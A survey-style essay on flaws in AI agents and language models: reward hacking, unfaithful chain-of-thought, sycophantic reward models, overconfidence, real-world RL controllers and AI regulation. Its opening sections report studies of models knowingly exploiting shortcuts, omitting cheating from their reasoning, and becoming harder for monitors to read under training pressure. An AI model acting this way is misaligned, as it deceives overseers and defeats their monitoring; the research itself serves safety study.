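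Six of the seven agents showed awareness of the problem in at least 88% of the runs where both judges agreed that they had cheated. So prior knowledge let them identify the shortcut but didn't stop them from using it. Further training on varied data would not obviously help, since the agents could already identify the misleading cue. The reward or the instructions would have to favor the honest solution. All seven models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

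### Does the written reasoning show what drove the answer?

Most current models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An operator can read this reasoning without a saliency map or a probe, but it can be sensible and lead to the right answer while leaving out what determined that answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They asked a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model switched to C when given the hint, the hint had influenced its answer, and an honest account should mention that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases on average and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Like the lazy opponent in Pong, the hint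 is a single cue that researchers can change while keeping everything else the same.

Rewarding correct answers on hard problems made the reasoning more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. Chen and colleagues also trained models on tasks that had a built-in way to get the reward without solving the problem. The models learned to use it more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

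A hint is easy enough to use that a model needs no written steps to follow it, but harder problems may force it to write more down. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore uses difficult tasks to measure whether a person can follow the text and whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Text can pass both tests and still be unfaithful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* uses a more practical measure, which is whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the text. Monitors that read the reasoning did much better than those that saw only actions and answers, and longer reasoning revealed more. The BaitBench agents fit this pattern, since during long tasks they often wrote about the flaw they were exploiting.

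Training can remove this advantage. Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which the reward depended partly on the written reasoning. During training, signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%, while words about cheating in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of cheating that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run that did not score the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before, so scoring the reasoning probably caused the change. The effect appeared in a single run, which was not part of any released model.

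Developers may not be able to prevent this just by never scoring the reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that the same weights usually produce the reasoning and the final answer, so a reward that makes answers look good can change the style of the reasoning too.

More capable models may also have less need to write out their reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied two warning signs at OpenAI that a model's reasoning may become harder to monitor. One is how well the model solves problems without written reasoning, and the other is how well it can control what its reasoning looks like when asked to. Models with lower perplexity before reinforcement learning were better at solving problems without written reasoning. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a value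 of 4 means the model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. Reinforcement learning could increase a model's control over what its reasoning looks like. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

Evidence from deployed models supports this. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*, found that the model's reasoning contained less incriminating information about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that lower perplexity is associated with more unwritten reasoning, and asks all the leading laboratories to publish the relationship for their models.

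The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes extra training that rewards reasoning for carrying information about the eventual output, without specifying which kind of misbehaviour to look for. This training substantially restored the usefulness of deliberately degraded reasoning, and improved predictions of undegraded models' behaviour on three safety tests. The resulting reasoning is more informative, but it can still leave out a cause of the model's behaviour.

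### Why a reward for correct answers favours confident guessing

Training a language model to predict text penalises it by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. This penalty is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies, so it directly encourages calibration. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one does not.

Suppose the original model gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B 30%, and on questions of this kind those really are the chances of being right. With the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, training in theory ends at

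π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

where π₀ is the original model, r(y) is the expected reward for answer y and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, the odds of A over B become (0.7 / 0.3) × e^(0.4 / 0.1) ≈ 127, so the model now answers A 99% of the time. It is still right only 70% of the time. The change earns more reward, but anyone who reads the 99% as confidence will be badly misled.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) describes a similar problem with confidence. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the expected calibration error of the model's probabilities rose from 0.007 to 0.074 after further training that included reinforcement learning.

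A model can also state its confidence in words. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found that for models trained on human preferences, these statements were usually better calibrated than the probabilities the models assigned to their answers, often with half the error. But a reward for correctness doesn't depend on these statements, so training on it doesn't teach the model to make them accurate.

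A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else also discourages the model from admitting ignorance. "I don't know" earns 0, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most benchmarks create the same incentive. OpenAI's accompanying article compares two of its models on short factual questions. One answered nearly everything and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The other declined 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The first model scores slightly higher on accuracy, even though it gave almost three times as many false answers.

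Kalai and colleagues propose announcing a confidence threshold t and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where a correct answer earns 1 point and declining to answer earns 0. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. If a model is 60% confident, its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should decline. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer.

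Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, change the reward used in training instead. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and receives

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The second part is the Brier score. Suppose the model's answer has a 30% chance of being right. If it claims 90% confidence, the expected Brier score is 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.81 = 0.57, and the expected reward is 0.30 − 0.57 = −0.27. If it admits to 30%, the Brier score falls to 0.21 and the reward rises to 0.09. Under a reward for correctness alone, both claims would earn 0.30.

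Both parts of the formula are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could give an absurd answer, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score every time. With the combined reward, a model that states its confidence accurately earns p² on average when its answer has probability p of being right, so it always does best to give the answer most likely to be right. Some other ways of scoring confidence would remove this incentive. If the logarithmic penalty used for text replaced the Brier score, an answer with a 30% chance of being right, given with 30% confidence, would earn 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0.

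On questions that require combining facts from several articles, Damani and colleagues' model got about 63% right after ordinary training and 62% after training with the new reward. Its calibration error was 0.37 with ordinary training and 0.03 with the new reward. A model that was 63% accurate and always claimed to be certain would have an error of 0.37. The new reward also beat the ordinary one on kinds of question that were not in the training data, though the model's confidence was less accurate there than on familiar questions. Conformal margins and other corrections fitted to familiar cases have the same limitation.

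Researchers disagree about whether longer reasoning improves calibration. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025), Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with similar models that answer more directly, and found the reasoning models better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), Mei and colleagues found that reasoning models often state more than 85% confidence even when they are wrong, and that more reasoning makes them more overconfident. The high confidence levels in the second study are compatible with the first result, because a model can be better calibrated than another and still be overconfident. But the two studies, which used different models and questions, do seem to differ on the effect of additional reasoning.

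### How a reward model's preferences spread

When no program can check an answer, the reward comes from a reward model, which can have biases of its own. It learns from pairs of answers by assuming that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r is the score it gives each answer. If people prefer the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time, the reward model learns to give length a bonus of ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41.

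Training can turn people's small preference for longer answers, which they choose six times out of ten, into a near-certainty. If a model originally writes the longer answer half the time, the formula for the trained policy with β = 0.1 raises the odds of the longer answer to e^(0.41 / 0.1), or about 58 to 1, so the trained model writes it 98% of the time. With β = 1, the share would be only 60%, but such a strong penalty would also limit the improvements that the developers want.

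In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues found that answers earned higher rewards mostly by becoming longer in the three settings they studied. When they replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, reinforcement learning still produced most of the improvement in tests of answer quality. Those tests also relied on a judge's preferences, so they too may have been biased toward longer answers.

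Agreement with the user works in a similar way. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined the reward model used for Claude 2. When a user stated a false belief, the reward model scored a convincing endorsement of it above a plain correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that also helpfully explained the mistake above the endorsement, but for the most difficult misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time.

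Reward models also learn shortcuts of their own, which add to the bias from the people who compare answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested reward models and language models used as judges on five features: length, lists and headings, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. They rewrote answers to increase one feature at a time. The models chose the rewritten answer in more than 60% of cases, and their choices disagreed with people's about 40% of the time. Across the five features, the average correlation was −0.12 with human preference and +0.36 with a strong reward model's preference, so the reward model tended to reward features that people slightly disliked.

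Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that the reward models they tested gave higher scores to answers that claimed high confidence, regardless of the answers' quality. Training on such scores would worsen the overconfidence described above.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger, then withdrew it within days. The company explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in standard tests and small user trials, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

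Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models by training them on extra pairs in which the answer with more of the unwanted feature was the worse one. This is the same remedy as moving the coin in CoinRun. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, and they did no worse on a general test of reward models. The improvement was modest, and someone first had to work out which five features to correct.

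## Are these weaknesses under-studied for how much they matter?

A research gap is worth filling only if the weakness does harm in practice. Most of the agents above play games, where a failure loses points. A much smaller group has controlled balloons, cooling plants, fusion experiments and drones. Their engineers had to decide which weaknesses they could tolerate and which needed a safeguard.

### Agents in charge of real machines

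Loon, a company owned by Google's parent, provided internet access from balloons in the stratosphere. Each balloon could only rise or sink, so to stay near one place it had to find a height where the wind blew the right way. Bellemare, Candido and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous Navigation of Stratospheric Balloons Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to do this. Their main problem was uncertainty, because forecasts of these winds are often wrong and a balloon can measure the wind only at its own height. A separate statistical model therefore estimated the uncertainty of each wind value, and the agent received those estimates as part of its input. The researchers also added random errors to the simulated winds. In a 39-day experiment over the Pacific Ocean, the agent did better than Loon's earlier controller.

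Google's first system for cooling its data centres only recommended settings, and operators decided whether to apply them. *Safety-First AI for Autonomous Data Centre Cooling and Industrial Control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators found this took too much effort. The next version acted on its own every five minutes. It discarded any action in which it had low confidence and checked the rest against limits set by the operators. The data centre's local control system then checked them again. If something went wrong, the plant returned to its ordinary rules, and operators could take over at any time. They also kept the system within a narrower range than it could have used, which reduced the savings, but it still cut the energy used for cooling by about 30% on average.

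People cannot approve decisions that come too fast. In *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) had an agent control 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second to hold hot gas in shape inside a Swiss fusion device. The agent had trained in a simulator that was unreliable in some conditions, so the researchers designed the training to keep the agent away from those conditions. A conventional controller started each experiment and handed control to the agent at a set time.

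Drone racing allows a direct comparison with people. The drone in *Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots. But its vision system relied on the track looking as it had in training, while the pilots could cope with a change in lighting. The pilots could also keep flying after a crash if their drone still worked, which the agent had never learned to do.

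Agents are not always this fragile. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, trained a four-legged robot entirely in simulation, and it then walked through mud, snow and thick vegetation that the simulator did not contain. Reinforcement learning has also made driving policies less fragile. A policy that only copies human drivers has few near-collisions to learn from, and *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) reports that adding reinforcement learning cut failures in the most difficult test scenarios by more than 38%.

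Robustness and confidence mattered in nearly all these projects, and the engineers handled much of the problem outside the policy network, with limits, second checks and fallback controllers. Explanation methods play little part in the published accounts. Where a system has a simple safe state, an agent inside good limits can be useful without anyone understanding it, so explainability may matter less there than its researchers suppose. A cooling plant can return to its ordinary rules, but a car at speed has no equally simple safe state. The published cases are also a favourable sample, because companies rarely write papers about agents that failed a safety review.

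None of these agents made decisions about individual people, so unfair treatment did not arise. The agents for which it would matter most, such as those for treating sepsis, have mainly been tested on old records.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers and users of "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of electricity, gas and water supplies and of regulated products such as lifts, as well as systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Several of the Act's articles correspond closely to the four weaknesses.

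| Article | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 13 | Those who use the system can interpret its output, and its instructions state its accuracy and what may reduce it |
| 14 | The people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice anomalies, avoid trusting it too readily, and override or stop it |
| 15 | It is accurate and robust enough for its purpose, and if it keeps learning in use, its provider limits the risk of biased outputs distorting its future inputs |
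| 86 | People seriously affected by certain decisions can obtain an explanation of the system's role |

Article 15 covers the feedback loop in which an agent's own choices skew its data. But the act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and it does not specify how to measure this for an agent or which explanation methods are acceptable. A company might offer a saliency map under Article 13, even though such maps did not help people identify a Ms. Pac-Man agent's goal.

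The technical standards that are supposed to fill in these details are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. Partly because of this delay, legislators postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, these articles don't require companies to show that their high-risk agents are robust or explainable.

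Aviation has its own safety rules, and its regulators have left reinforcement learning until last. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed specifications in response to the part of the AI Act that contains Articles 13 to 15. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they cover supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow. EASA's separate concept paper, which offers guidance rather than rules, first covered reinforcement learning in a draft open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft also covers "advanced automation", in which the responsible person may not be present during the operation.

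In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks anyone seeking approval whether the evidence covers abnormal and extreme conditions, how the operator will detect a drop in performance after the system enters service, and whether the person can do what the design expects of them when something goes wrong. The agency warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough alone. An explanation has to suit the safety and operational context, so a pilot and an accident investigator might need different ones.

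These questions are harder to answer for an agent than for a classifier. An assessor can check whether a classifier's training pictures represent the conditions of use, but for an agent the assessor also has to examine the simulator, the reward and how the agent explored. The first industry standard for machine learning in aircraft starts with supervised learning and does not yet cover these additional checks. The standard is still a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, according to *WG-114*, the web page of the EUROCAE working group writing it. A separate analysis of its gaps for reinforcement learning is due on 30 June 2027.

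Researchers have started work on the missing methods. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts an existing procedure for building a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, and tries it on a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes an agent that learned to manage aircraft in a simulation of the London control centre, built with data from more than 20 million flights. Its developers, who include the UK's air navigation service, made explainability the goal of their safety work, so in this field at least, potential users want to know why an agent acts.

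### How many papers would count as neglect?

The most striking evidence of neglect comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, searched the titles and abstracts for signs of human testing, and read the 253 papers that remained. Of these, 128 (0.7% of the original total) had tested a method on people, 109 had not, and 16 were off topic.

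That percentage is almost certainly too low. The second search looked for a word such as "human" or "user" closely followed by one of a few others, including "test", "evaluation", "feedback" and "interview". The list did not include "study", so the search would miss an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". It would also miss one that mentioned only "participants". The researchers never read the other 18,001 papers, but counted them all as untested in the headline figure.

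A general formula shows how much this could matter. If a search returns H papers, the true number is

T = H × P / R

where P is the share of the results that really belong and R is the share of all relevant papers that the search finds. Suh and colleagues measured P by reading the results (128 / 253 = 51%), but they did not measure R. If the search found every relevant paper, T is 128. If it found one in ten, T is 1,280, or 7% of the total. They consider an error of that size themselves and reply that 7% would still be very low.

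Smaller reviews suggest that even 7% may be too low for some parts of the field. Suh and colleagues cite two of them. In Nauta and colleagues' review of 300 papers from leading conferences, one in five had evaluated a method with users. In Wells and Bednarz's review of explainable reinforcement learning, 17 of 25 papers had no user testing, so eight (32%) did. With only 25 papers, the 95% interval runs from about 17% to 52%, and papers in a review are not a random sample. Still, a substantial minority of papers on explaining agents probably include some test on people.

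The quality of those tests is a better reason for concern, and a narrow keyword search does not account for it. Of the 237 relevant papers that Suh and colleagues read, 46% used words associated with human testing but tested nobody. Of the 128 that did test people, 13 did not report how many took part. Many of these 128 studies asked people whether an explanation was explainable, or compared it with an alternative that contained obvious errors. Others tested students when the intended users were doctors or pilots.

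There is a sizeable body of research on explaining agents. Saulières covers more than 250 papers published up to 2024, collected from 12 earlier surveys and an additional search. That is roughly one survey for every 20 papers, so the field has plenty of overviews. The total somewhat overstates the amount of work on explanation, because it includes 20 works on hierarchical policies, which divide a task into smaller ones, and only 12 of these were mainly about making the policy interpretable.

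In another survey, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write that research on attacks and defences has paid "comparatively little attention" to interpretability. The remark covers only security research, so it is not evidence of general neglect and does not conflict with the 250 papers on explanation. They also call research on the security of reinforcement learning comparatively limited, although their own tables list 28 defences, one of which was tested only on image classifiers. Survey authors have an obvious reason to describe their subject as neglected, so such statements deserve less weight than a count of published work.

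There seem to be no comparable counts for calibration and fairness in deep reinforcement learning, and keyword searches would not easily produce them because the terms have other meanings. In robotics, "calibration" often means adjusting a camera. "Fairness" can mean sharing network capacity evenly between devices, and "bias" is also a parameter in nearly every layer of a neural network. Suppose a search for "fairness" returned 2,000 papers, of which 5% were relevant, and a search for "calibration" returned 500, of which 30% were. If each search found half of the relevant papers, there would be 200 on fairness and 300 on calibration, even though the fairness search returned four times as many results.

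### Weaknesses that lower the score get studied

The history of individual faults is more informative than the totals. Overestimated values can lower an agent's score, so researchers developed Double DQN in 2015 and TD3 in 2018, and are still refining both. Primacy bias also lowers the score, and a large literature on plasticity grew within a few years. The paddle shortcut in Pong does not lower the training score, and nobody reported it until 2024, more than a decade after the first deep agents learned the game.

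Calibration has the same disadvantage as the shortcut, because a correction that changes none of an agent's actions cannot improve its ranking, however useful it would be to an operator. The argument that these weaknesses are under-studied is therefore most convincing for forecasts of success, reliance on the wrong cue, and proper tests of explanations. It is weak for overestimation and adversarial attacks.

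This pattern probably exists mainly because researchers test agents on the games they trained on. Scoring an image classifier on its training pictures would be a beginner's mistake, but the equivalent was normal for Atari agents for years. CoinRun, introduced in 2018, kept separate levels for testing. HackAtari and KAGE-Bench go further and change the behaviour or appearance of a game one feature at a time. These tools have made shortcuts measurable, but researchers can still publish a new algorithm with only scores on the original games.

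### Repeated runs and reliable scores

Even the scores were often unreliable. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves differed so much that they could have come from different algorithms. Many papers at the time reported five runs or fewer.

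More runs would solve the problem, at a cost. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between two algorithms, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

runs of each, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. If d is half of σ, n is 63. With five runs each, the difference would have to be about 1.8σ. A laboratory that can afford only five runs is likely to spend them on the score that reviewers expect, with none left for a changed version of the task.

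Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, looked for a solution that takes less computation. They ran several algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games and found that some published rankings did not hold up once they allowed for chance. They recommended reporting confidence intervals and averaging only the middle half of the results.

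Practice has improved unevenly since then. The HackAtari and primacy-bias studies use this average, and Mittag and colleagues trained ten agents for each task. But UNIQ's test of its calibration step used single runs, and Brown and Young's maze experiments used one run per training history. Better statistics also don't change what researchers measure, so a narrow interval around Pong's training score would not have revealed the shortcut.

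### Are people too expensive to test?

Suh and colleagues acknowledge that suitable participants can be hard to find. Cost is not a very good reason to avoid studies with ordinary volunteers, since paying everyone who finished the HackAtari study would have cost at most £1,600, before fees and the researchers' own time. Finding specialists is a more serious obstacle, because few people qualify for a study that needs intensive-care doctors or air traffic controllers. Some of the papers that Suh and colleagues read had only two or three experts.

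Explanations are also hard to check, because nobody knows the full reason for a deep agent's move and so there is no correct explanation to compare them with. Researchers get around this by planting a fault, as in the experiments with hint pixels, the coffee recipes and the StarCraft agent. Planted faults are usually simple, because the experimenter has to be able to describe them, and a method that finds them may still miss a fault that arose on its own. The lack of a known correct explanation therefore limits what a study can prove, but it doesn't justify leaving explanations untested.

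Attacks are much easier to score. A researcher can limit each pixel to a change of at most ε, a small number, and measure the drop in return:

drop = J(π) − J(π, attack), with every pixel changed by at most ε

A defence works to the extent that it makes the drop in performance smaller. The test needs no participants, and anyone with the same agent can repeat it. There is no such formula for whether an explanation would help a controller notice a mistake. Even so, Wu and colleagues report that the field still has no common standard for evaluating robustness under attack, and that most studies use their own tasks and attacks. They also find that researchers pay too little attention to safety limits, computing requirements and the need to respond in real time, which are the first things an engineer with a real machine would ask about.

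### The move to language models

Some researchers who once trained game-playing agents now work on language models, which could have left work on the older problems unfinished. This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Saulières's collection stops in 2024, so it cannot show a recent decline, and many of the studies of game and robot agents described above date from 2025 or 2026.

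The move has also brought more work on calibration and biased rewards, some of which could be useful for other agents. Damani and colleagues' reward requires only a stated confidence and a result that is right or wrong. For a robot that either picks up a box or drops it, engineers could add an output that predicts its chance of success and train that output with the same Brier penalty. They would still need to check the predictions on unfamiliar boxes. Methods that monitor a model's written reasoning would not help with this robot, because it does not write any.
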